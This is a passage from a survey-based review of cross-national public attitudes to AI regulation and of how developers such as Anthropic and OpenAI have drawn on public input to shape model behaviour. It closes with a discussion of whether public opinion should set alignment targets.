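Software set each feature at random, so the safety proposals had about as many government schemes and about as many international schemes as the innovation proposals. Any difference beyond chance in how often people chose the two groups must therefore come from the aim. An ordinary poll on whether people like the EU's approach to AI couldn't separate their views on safety from their views on state control or on the EU itself. Participants chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, but this didn't favour either aim because the order was also random.

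Overall, people chose safety proposals 12.5 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. That gap understates the preference, because in about three-sevenths of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. For the other four-sevenths, the share choosing safety is:

Share choosing safety = 50% + (7/8 × gap) = 50% + (7/8 × 12.5) ≈ 61%

The table shows the same calculation for each country and feature, using only pairs in which the proposals differed on that feature. An asterisk marks results too close to 50% to count as a preference at the usual 5% significance level.

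| Country | Chose safety over innovation | Chose government over technology firms | Chose international over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 69% | 55% | 53% |
| Germany | 68% | 55% | 54% |
| US | 65% | 52% | 50%* |
| South Africa | 62% | 47%* | 56% |
| Brazil | 58% | 48% | 54% |
| India | 53%* | 51%* | 55% |
| China | 51%* | 59% | 46% |

In their main text, Lundgren and Tallberg mention only China as lacking a statistically significant preference for safety, but India's preference also falls just short of significance. The estimate for China is more precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 52%, so any preference for safety there must be small. India's could be as high as 55%.

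The other two features divide the countries differently. Chinese participants had the strongest preference for government control, while Brazilians slightly preferred to leave regulation to technology firms. Participants in five countries favoured international rules, but those in China favoured national ones and those in the US had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg link these two exceptions to China's and the US's position as leading AI powers. With only two such countries, many other explanations would fit as well.

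People can support regulation even if they only weakly prefer safety over innovation. Chinese participants agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI requires regulation, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. They were also the most likely to see AI as an opportunity, and across the whole study, people who saw AI as an opportunity cared less about putting safety first. Chinese participants may want regulation that also promotes growth.

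The policing questions were the most relevant to the use of data without consent, because the introduction mentioned facial recognition in public places and concerns about privacy. People chose safety in 60% of the policing pairs where the aims differed, almost the same as for the workplace (61%) and warfare (62%). But "safety against AI harms" could mean protection from a wrongful arrest as easily as control over one's own image, so the result is little evidence of what people think about consent.

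### Trust, personal data and use

The 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI brings together several larger surveys. In one, the polling company Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 48% trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data, compared with 47% a year earlier. A much larger share, 79%, wanted companies to have to say when a product uses AI, and support was widespread in all 30 countries.

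The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports results for a similar question about governments. On average across its member countries, 32% were confident that government agencies using AI would protect personal information from misuse, while 43% expected AI to provide services better suited to their needs. The difference between Ipsos's 48% for companies and the OECD's 32% for governments doesn't show that people trust companies more. The surveys covered different countries, and Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement, while the OECD used a scale from 0 to 10 and counted only answers of 6 or more as confident.

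Countries differ sharply over some uses of AI. In a 21-country survey that Ipsos ran for Google, more than 20% of people in Nigeria, India and the United Arab Emirates were "extremely excited" about using AI for companionship, while 36% of people in the US and 34% in Canada were not excited at all. These answers measure enthusiasm rather than what people would permit.

Two newer surveys, each covering 37 countries, came out in September 2026. Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), though worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Pew Research Center found pessimism about AI's effects on jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The pessimism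 about jobs was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). The two surveys' findings are compatible, because a person can feel positive about AI and still expect it to destroy jobs.

These results are all about trust, mood, expectations or regulation, and none measures whether people would agree to training on their data. Direct evidence on consent comes mainly from Europe, the US and Australia. In the People vs Big Tech poll, opposition to training without permission varied by 14 points across six EU countries. The Deezer poll on AI music included Brazil and Japan, but it concerned copyrighted songs. Indians and Chinese people care less than Germans about putting safety first, so they may be more willing to let companies train on their conversations. These surveys can't show that, because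 someone can be excited about AI and still expect a company to ask permission.

### When a different question reverses the order

Small changes in a question can alter which countries seem most cautious. The Google survey asked whether it was more important to use AI to advance science, medicine and other fields, or to use regulation to protect industries that AI might affect. Across the 21 countries, 58% chose advances and 41% protection. Ipsos (2026) presents this as a preference for progress over protecting industries, while Lundgren and Tallberg found a preference for safety over innovation.

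Both findings can be true because the surveys offered different choices. Google's question linked innovation to medicine and regulation to the interests of industries, while Lundgren and Tallberg's set innovation against people's safety. A nurse who wants AI to find new drugs but also wants protection from faulty AI could easily choose innovation in Google's survey and safety in the other.

The order of the countries also differs between the two surveys. Indians seemed more cautious about AI than Germans in the Google survey, where 46% of Indians preferred advances, the lowest share in any country, compared with 63% of Germans. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Germans were far more likely than Indians to put safety first. Indians may be more worried about protecting jobs and industries than about other harms from AI, but neither survey tested that.

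A similar reversal appears in two surveys of trust in government, both from the first half of 2025. Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Pew asked people how much they trusted their own country to regulate it effectively (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*).

| Country | Trusted their government (Ipsos) | Trusted their country (Pew) |
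|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 76% | 74% |
| India | 65% | 89% |
| US | 31% | 44% |

In both surveys, people in Indonesia and India report much more trust than people in the US, so that difference is probably real. But Ipsos found more trust among Indonesians than Indians, and Pew found the opposite. So a single survey's ranking of countries is much less reliable than a large gap that appears in two surveys.

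### Who answers in each country

A country's survey results also depend on who takes part. Online panels tend to miss people who are poor, live in rural areas or have little education, and in poorer countries these groups make up more of the population.

This can make a country look like a leader in AI when most of its people have barely heard of it. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG online survey, more than 80% of Indian employees said they regularly used AI at work. Pew, which interviewed people in India in person, found that only 46% of adults there had heard or read even a little about AI. The questions differ, and employees are not typical of all adults, but the gap is large. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports more use of AI, and more trust in it, in emerging economies than in advanced ones. Stanford HAI points out that in data on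 whole populations, use is higher in richer countries.

The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. Those controls help, but people who join online panels may still differ from people of the same age and education who don't. For example, a young graduate in Mumbai who joins panels may use AI much more than a young graduate in a small town who doesn't.

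Weighting has the same limit, and it also makes results less precise. Only 5% of Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian participants were in the lowest education group, or about 107 people. To make up for the shortage, Dynata counted some participants more than 17 times as heavily as the average. When weights average 1, a standard approximation for the loss of precision is:

Effective sample size = number of participants / (1 + SD²)

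SD is the standard deviation of the weights, which measures how much they vary. In India it was 2.39, so the 2,060 participants give about as much precision as 307 people with equal weights. In China the weights varied little, so the 2,036 participants give about as much precision as 1,925 equally weighted people. The Indian estimate is therefore much less certain than the Chinese one. Without weights, the preference for safety becomes statistically significant in both countries, but the Indian sample is then much better educated than India's population.

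Online panels can also hide differences between countries. A software engineer in São Paulo and one in London may have more in common with each other than either has with farmers in their own country. If a survey reaches mainly people like them, Brazil and Britain will look more alike than they are.

### How people answer

People in some countries are more inclined to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Suppose 55% of people in one country trust AI companies and nobody agrees out of habit. In another country, 10% agree with every statement, and half of the others trust AI companies. The second country's result is:

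10% + (90% × 0.5) = 55%

Two countries can look equally trusting of AI companies in a survey even when people in one trust them more, if people in the other are more inclined to agree with statements regardless of content. If trust were equal, this habit would make the country where it is more common look more trusting. It would also raise agreement with opposite statements, such as being excited about AI and being nervous about it. When a country scores high on both, its people may have mixed feelings, or many of them may just tend to agree.

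People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Chinese participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's study rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which the researchers attribute to answering habits rather than greater support. This is one reason to rely on participants' choices between proposals, since someone who rates everything highly must still pick one from each pair.

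A participant in China may still pick government control because it seems safer to tell a stranger, and random assignment can't correct for that. Careless answers also pull results towards 50%, so a country with more careless participants will seem to have weaker preferences. Only 47% of Indian participants passed a demanding attention check, compared with 72% in South Africa. Carelessness might therefore have weakened the Indian result, but it doesn't explain the Chinese one well, since 69% passed there. When Lundgren and Tallberg repeated the analysis with only the people who passed, the pattern across countries hardly changed.

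Differences in how many people answer a question also affect comparisons between countries. In Pew's survey, 50% of Americans and 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but about a quarter of Indians gave no answer, compared with 2% of Americans. Among people who answered, 51% of Americans and 26% of Indians were more concerned, which reduces the gap from 31 points to 25. Pew also interviewed people face to face in India but used online questionnaires and phone calls in the US, and people tend to give more agreeable answers to an interviewer than in an online questionnaire.

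### What the words mean

Professional translators prepared Lundgren and Tallberg's questionnaire, but even a good translation can change a question. The usual German word for safety, *Sicherheit*, also means security, and so does the Chinese *anquan*. A German or Chinese reader may think of crime or national defence where an English speaker would think of a faulty product. Both languages have this ambiguity, so it can't explain the gap between Germany and China, but it could affect comparisons with Britain or the US. Researchers could check by randomly assigning bilingual people to one language version and comparing the answers.

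People with different experience of AI can understand the same question differently, even when the translation is perfect. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per person and the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI. That share was 53% in Japan and 12% in Kenya. A Japanese office worker may answer with a particular chatbot in mind, while a Kenyan farmer may be guessing what "AI" means.

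Pew's Indian results suggest how much guessing there may be. Although 89% of adults trusted their country to regulate AI, only 46% had reported hearing anything about it, so at least 43% trusted India to regulate a technology they hadn't reported hearing of. Their answers probably reflect a real trust in the government in general, rather than an opinion about AI.

### Disagreement within countries

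Countries differ less from one another than the people in each country do. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, and published each country's average and standard deviation. From these it is possible to work out how much of the variation in answers lies between countries:

Variance of the country averages / total variance = 0.07 / (0.07 + 2.57) ≈ 3%

The other 97% of the variation is between people in the same country. Some of that comes from careless answering, which exaggerates how much people disagree. But even if half of the variation within countries were noise, differences between countries would account for only about 5% of the rest.

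Views on AI can differ more between age groups in one country than between countries. In Pew's survey, 46% of Israelis under 35 were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. That gap is 31 points, while the gap between the most and least excited of the 25 countries, Israel at 29% and Canada at 9%, is 20 points. Awareness can also vary widely by age. In Greece, 68% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. Views also differ by party in the US, where 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

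Social position seems to matter less than country in the choice experiment. People with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job were about 7 points less likely than people with none of these to choose safety when the proposals differed on it. The gap between the UK and China was 18 points. The 7-point gap may also partly reflect nationality, because far more of the Indian and Chinese participants had high incomes (48% and 35%) than the British ones (13%), and preferences for safety were weakest in India and China. The published results don't show whether Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for this.

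A pattern among individuals may not hold among countries. The OECD found that people who trust public institutions tend to be more optimistic about government use of AI, but high-trust countries aren't necessarily more optimistic than low-trust ones. Lundgren and Tallberg's results suggest something similar about risk. Individuals who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety, yet Germans had a stronger preference for safety than Brazilians, even though Pew found more concern in Brazil (48%) than in Germany (29%). A country's level of worry is therefore a poor guide to the rules its people want, and probably a worse one to their views on consent, which none of these surveys covered.

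## How have developers and researchers used public views to set model behaviour?

Developers have trained an experimental model on principles from the public, reworded a model specification after a survey, and scored finished models against criteria that a crowd wrote. Members of the public made suggestions and ranked answers, but developers and their research partners chose the questions and decided what to do with the results. The gaps researchers have measured between people and models mostly concern politics, sexual content and how far a model should let adults make their own decisions.

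### A constitution from American votes

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the earliest full example, which began in 2023. Anthropic was already training its Claude models on a constitution, a set of written principles. In this method, a model compares possible answers against the principles, and its choices replace many of the human ratings used in ordinary training. Anthropic and a research organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried the method with principles from the public.

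They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They turned away people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Pew Research Center had found in March 2023 that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add statements for others to vote on. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and instructions that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as reporting illegal activity.

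To choose among these, software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and calculated a consensus score for each statement:

Consensus score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. If 86% of each group agreed, it scored 0.74 and passed. If everyone in one group agreed but only 72% of the other did, it scored 0.72 and failed, even though the average of the two groups was also 86%. The size of a group doesn't affect the score, so a large group can't outvote a small one. This protects small groups, but it also excludes the most disputed questions, so the constitution contains no guidance on how a model should handle them.

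Huang and colleagues set the cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, so that training would be more likely to work. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half of the 275 missed the cut-off, though a longer constitution would have included more of them.

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed about as well on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing.

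Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution. Lower bias is a good result but weak evidence that the model did what the participants wanted. A more direct test would have participants compare answers from both models without knowing which was which.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI later set up a team to bring public feedback into its models, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic* reports. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the team's main published project, which tested the company's model specification (the Model Spec) against the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

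About a third of the participants lived in the United States. All participants had to read English, though they could explain their answers in their own language. In countries such as Japan and Chile, the English requirement probably favoured people with more education and more contact with other countries.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. In one, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their ranking, without reading the Spec. OpenAI had generated most of the answers to represent different opinions.

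OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would have matched people's 50% of the time.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI points out that many of the Spec's rules are open to interpretation and that a different model might rank the answers differently. It adds that the model it used had already learned from human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training. The figure also doesn't measure how well ChatGPT's behaviour matches what people want, because a chatbot can break rules that its users support.

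Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording, and checked whether the ranker then agreed more often with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model judged whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, including that participants would want a model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent.

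Either method can misrepresent people's views. Someone who prefers a political speech to a refusal in one conversation hasn't endorsed a general rule about political speeches. OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with the participants.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) report what happened to three of the proposals.

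| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Make clear that persuasive political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Postponed for more research and product work |

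The October version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains the new political wording. It still bars models from writing a letter that uses a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, though they may offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at him personally. It also still limits erotica to particular contexts.

The old wording already allowed general political persuasion, so the adopted change clarified an existing permission. The other two proposals, which would have loosened restrictions, were not adopted. OpenAI had warned that public input was less likely to change the rules with the highest authority, which users can't override. These include the rule against targeted political manipulation.

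OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping that rule. Participants judged each answer as a single user might, and the survey didn't ask them to consider the effect of millions of tailored messages. People may want help persuading a neighbour and still not want a political campaign to use the same technique on them. The result is also compatible with the opposition to AI voting advice in YouGov's April survey, since writing a speech on request is different from advising a voter.

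OpenAI's staff made the decisions, weighing participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and practical limits such as whether a model can reliably infer what a user intends. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one source of changes, along with internal testing, new safety policies and new products. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises earlier participatory projects for taking people's input without giving them power over the final model, a criticism that also applies to OpenAI's project.

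### How CoVal turns criteria into a score

A ranking shows which answer someone preferred, but not why. The OpenAI survey also collected criteria for good answers, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned them into a way of scoring models.

After ranking the four answers to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (an answer should avoid this) to 10 (an answer should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. After the researchers removed unclear and irrelevant entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

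In the full version of the dataset, each criterion that an answer meets adds to or subtracts from its score:

Contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

The total is then divided by the highest total any answer could reach. The table shows this calculation for the manager's question about hiring. The criteria are paraphrased from real ones, but the ratings are invented.

| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution if met |
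|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about the legal risks | +8 | 16 | +16 |
| Keep a neutral tone | +3 | 16 | +6 |
| Give examples of successful women leaders | +10 | 1 | +10 |
| Suggest advertising the job to men only | −9 | 16 | −18 |

The best possible answer meets the first three criteria and avoids the last, for a total of 32. An answer that only warns about the law and stays neutral scores 22/32, or 0.69. If it also suggests advertising to men only, its score falls to 4/32, or 0.13.

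Under the formula, having 16 times as many raters only doubles a criterion's contribution. Participants didn't see the criteria others wrote, so each written criterion has only one rater. If that rating is 10, the criterion counts as much as a ready-made one that 16 people gave an average of 5. People probably write criteria they care about, so a few individuals can noticeably affect a prompt's score.

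A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict, and an answer's score is the share of those criteria it meets. This version is easier to understand, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part before, to rank answers to 140 of the prompts. Each prompt had three answers: the crowd's earlier favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. People ranked the higher-scoring answer above the lower-scoring one in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one order for each prompt, the higher-scoring answer ranked above the other in about 75% of comparisons.

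The two figures differ because people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A score that ranks A first matches the majority's preference but not that of the other 40%. No single score could match more people, so a result just above 60% doesn't necessarily mean that the criteria were poor.

The 75% may overstate the scores' accuracy, though. On the original four answers, CoVal matched only 61% of the crowd's comparisons, and CoVal-core 58%. These lower rates are surprising because the original answers varied more in score, and Hitzig and colleagues found that the scores predict better when the gap between two answers' scores is larger. In the new test, one answer had been rewritten to meet the criteria. If people liked it for some other reason, such as extra detail, the scores would look more accurate than they are. Comparing it with the generally improved version reduces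 this problem, but the two rewrites could still differ in length or detail.

Hitzig and colleagues also scored five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. All scored well above 50%, and an internal version that complied more often with harmful requests scored lowest. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research. A model trained to maximise the score might learn to write long answers that address each criterion only superficially.

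### What people disagree about

Some criteria in CoVal contradict each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to give only those advantages, with no moral commentary, while another wanted it to discuss men's power over women.

The disagreement can remain even in CoVal-core. For a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", the core criteria included both using a neutral tone free of personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would not consider that affirmation neutral. GPT-5's chat version received credit for meeting both criteria, although its suggested script left a blank for the family's own belief. People could disagree about whether such a script affirms anything.

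Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, looked for disagreement in answers to a more open question. They analysed the PRISM survey, in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries wrote an average of 40 words each about how an AI model should always behave. The researchers coded which values each person mentioned and whether the person wanted or rejected them.

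Truthfulness was the value mentioned most often, with 49% asking for it. Most others came up in fewer than a quarter of answers. These percentages measure which values came to mind, so they are poor estimates of how many people would support each value if asked about it. For example, hardly any of the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness can have wanted a chatbot that lies.

Among those who did mention it, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. On a disputed medical question, a model that follows the experts could satisfy the second group and annoy the third. A developer who trained a model to be "truthful" would still have to decide which group to satisfy.

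People disagreed more openly about how human a model should seem and how strict its safety rules should be. Some asked for such rules, while others objected to "censorship". Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. A rating of two answers can't record that distinction, because a user who prefers the polite answer may still want to be able to ask for a blunt one later.

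The exact percentages depend on how the researchers read the answers. A second person coded a tenth of them independently, and the two coders' agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. This statistic compares agreement with what chance would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each coder finds a value in 10% of answers, they would agree on 82% of answers by chance, mostly because both leave most answers unmarked. A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that they agree on about 91% of all answers, but on only 37% of those that at least one coder marked. The finding that people define truthfulness differently is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the less common values.

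Larger and more varied datasets could show whether these disagreements correspond to differences between countries. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built for Meta, with 15,000 participants recruited through YouGov in five countries. It covers several languages, so it is better for comparing countries than OpenAI's study, though five countries are still a small part of the world.

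For *PLURAL*, a dataset published in July 2026, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared answers from different models, including some trained on the dataset. The researchers had hoped to include Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but too few people there used Prolific. They chose questions that made differences in values easier to see, so the models' answers to ordinary questions probably differ less.

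In October, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) introduced Re3Culture, which links participants' answers on established values surveys with principles for AI and with answers to value-laden questions. Researchers could use these links to check whether someone who rates tradition highly in a survey also wants a chatbot to defer to tradition.

### Do models and people have the same priorities?

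Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, gave people and AI models the same test of how they rank five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy (letting users decide for themselves) and equity. The test sets each value against every other in ten scenarios, one for each pair.

In one scenario, a user has had a bad day at work and wants a letter of resignation, effective immediately. The user has limited savings and no other job. The AI can first go through the financial risks, which the study counts as helpfulness, or just write the letter, which it counts as autonomy.

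The final sample had 1,649 US adults from Prolific. Mitic and colleagues made sure it included at least 100 people from each of five political positions, but it doesn't represent the country. They tested 27 models from six families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, using 21 wordings of each scenario, and kept the 23 models with the most consistent answers.

| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first | Largest share of any model's choices |
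|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 | 39% |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 | 33% |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 | 16% |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 | 26% |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 | 38% |

About 37% of participants put autonomy or helpfulness first, but no model did. About 60% of participants gave autonomy more weight than any model did.

### The reversed-order check

Participants saw each scenario twice, with the order of the two options reversed the second time. A choice counted only if the participant picked the same option both times, which happened in 79% of cases. Someone who guessed at random would pass this check half the time, and someone who always picked the first option would never pass it.

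Inconsistent pairs of answers make up 21% of cases. If they all came from guessing, another 21% of cases would be guesses that happened to match, since guesses match half the time. About a quarter of the choices that counted (21/79) would then be guesses.

Mitic and colleagues found that participants took nine seconds longer on the scenarios they answered inconsistently, which suggests that they found these choices difficult and weren't clicking carelessly. But participants typically finished the whole test in about 14 minutes, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. The consistency check is good at removing choices that depend on the order of the options, but it can't show whether people would choose the same way a month later.

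### How much depends on the five values and ten scenarios?

The figure of 32.6% for safety is less reliable than it looks, because at least a fifth of the people counted as putting safety first must have had it tied with another value. At most ten choices counted for each participant, so a lead of one choice is a lead of at least 10 percentage points. But safety's average lead over the runner-up in this group was only 7.9 points.

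The average lead was larger for autonomy (15.4 points) and equity (20.3 points). Mitic and colleagues conclude that the few people who put equity first care about it strongly. The same pattern could appear if software broke ties in favour of whichever value came earlier in the study's list, which starts with safety and ends with autonomy and equity. If so, the true share of people who put safety first would be smaller than reported, and the share who put autonomy first would probably be larger. That would widen the gap between people and models.

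The design also limits how strongly a person or model can appear to favour a value. Each value is an option in only four of the ten scenarios, so no value can get more than 40% from a person or model that answers everything consistently. Mitic and colleagues report that no model gives a majority of its weight to one value, but the test makes a majority almost impossible. The model with 39% for safety must have chosen safety nearly every time it was an option.

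This limit affects one of the study's most striking claims, that two imaginary models, one devoted to honesty and one to autonomy, would suit people better than all 23 real ones. The study measures how well a model suits a person like this:

Fit = sum, over the five values, of (person's weight × model's weight)

A person might give autonomy a weight of 40% and each of the four other values 15%. The imaginary autonomy model gives autonomy 100%, so its fit with that person is 0.40. A real model that chose autonomy at every opportunity, and otherwise divided its choices evenly, would have the same weights as the person. Its fit would be only 0.25 (0.4 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.15 × 0.15), although it made the choices that an autonomy model should make. The comparison therefore favours the imaginary models.

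The finding that no model puts autonomy first doesn't depend on that calculation. The 40% limit can't explain it either, since the highest share for autonomy was 16%. Replacing one scenario could raise that share by about 10 points at most. That might be enough to put autonomy first for a model whose other choices were spread very evenly, but not for most models.

The labels are a more serious problem, because a single scenario represents each pair of values. Many people would call it helpful to write the resignation letter as requested, and would see the talk about savings as safety or even interference. With those labels, the same choices would produce different rankings, and helpfulness might rank first for some models.

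A different list of values would also change the results. Mitic and colleagues point out that if a sixth value drew support equally from the other five, autonomy would still not come first in any model. But the share of people whose top value is not the top value of any model, now 37%, could become much larger or smaller. If the test included privacy, for instance, some people who now put autonomy first might choose privacy instead.

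The raw choices avoid most of these problems. The largest majority of participants, 74%, favoured autonomy in a scenario about satire, while most models chose the other option. Models went against the human majority in three of the ten scenarios. The difference is real, but smaller than the table of first choices suggests.

### Newer models and autonomy

The gap on autonomy seems to be growing. Mitic and colleagues found that newer versions gave autonomy less weight in five of the six model families. The decline was concentrated in scenarios where safety wasn't at stake. In those scenarios, the share of choices that favoured autonomy fell by an average of 22 percentage points between the oldest and newest model in each family. It fell from 67% to 3% for DeepSeek and from 23% to zero for GPT, but rose slightly for Grok, from 31% to 33%.

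In high-stakes scenarios the average hardly changed, but only because opposite changes cancelled out. Gemini fell from 35% to zero, while Grok rose from zero to 41%. Each percentage is based on about 40 answers or fewer, many of them to reworded versions of the same few scenarios, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

The study tested models with their default settings, so it can't show how much autonomy users get when they ask for it. For example, a chatbot may write a resignation letter without giving advice if the user asks it to. The defaults still matter because many users never change them, as the low use of privacy settings suggests.

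## Should public opinion decide what AI models are aligned to?

Many people want a say in how AI develops, though they may not mean that a poll should choose a model's alignment target. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a September poll of 1,502 registered US voters. Voters in both parties wanted the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide how AI develops. Half said AI was moving too fast, yet AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about.

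The sponsor was a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Bores lost a congressional primary this year after a political group funded partly by the AI industry spent more than $7.6 million against him. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying that with AI, "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs". His own poll is an example, because few people would side with billionaires against the public. When Fox News asked voters which institution should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

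### Reasons to follow the public

A few companies decide how the most widely used models behave, and their staff are unelected. According to *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), the main argument for consulting the public is that a fair procedure gives people a say in decisions that affect them.

However, a survey gives people much less power than an election, because respondents can't remove a developer that ignores them the way voters can remove a government. After OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec, the company's staff decided which changes to adopt. Consultation adds more legitimacy if the developer promises beforehand to publish the results and explain any departure from them.

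Another argument for following public opinion is that it is fair to people who bear the risks of AI. A photographer whose pictures are used to train a model may never use it, so users' ratings won't reflect her interests. A survey of the general public would include people like her, but not many. If 1% of adults are professional artists, a poll of 1,000 will reach about ten of them, and their answers can move the result by one percentage point at most. Fairness is therefore a better reason to ask the people affected directly than to follow the majority.

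The public may also notice things that developers miss. In the comparison by Mitic and colleagues, about a fifth of participants put autonomy first, but no model did. Developers may have overlooked something, or participants may have judged single conversations without considering wider effects. A developer has to find out which explanation is right before changing the model.

Some developers may hope to avoid moral decisions altogether by leaving them to society. Baum argues that they can't, because anyone who bases an AI's values on society's must first make three choices:

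- Standing: whose views count?
- Measurement: how does the developer find out what those views are?
- Aggregation: how does the developer combine them?

A vote can't settle these questions on its own, because someone must first decide who votes and how. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel also doubts that methods for combining people's views can settle these questions.

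### Popular views can be wrong

Majorities have often supported laws that later generations found unjust, and a model trained to follow majority opinion would have supported those laws too. Defenders of public input can reply that small groups of experts have been just as wrong, with fewer people to correct them. That is a good argument against leaving every decision to developers, but it doesn't show that the majority is right.

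Large groups sometimes judge better than individuals. Suppose 1,001 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 51% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 74% of the time. If each person's chance is 49%, the majority will be right about 26% of the time, so voting amplifies a tendency to be wrong as much as a tendency to be right. The calculation also depends on people answering independently, which they don't do if they have all read the same headline. Baum adds that anyone who says a crowd gives better moral answers needs a standard of "better" other than the crowd's own opinion.

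Another objection, which goes back to the philosopher David Hume, is that facts alone don't establish what ought to be done. A poll can show that 73% of Americans would forbid AI from recommending how to vote. But concluding that developers should forbid it also requires a moral premise, such as "developers should respect large majorities on matters that affect elections".

People who favour following the public can accept this and defend the premise. How convincing it is depends on the subject. What people want is most of what matters in deciding how formal a chatbot should sound, but it matters very little in deciding whether a chatbot should treat members of an unpopular religion fairly.

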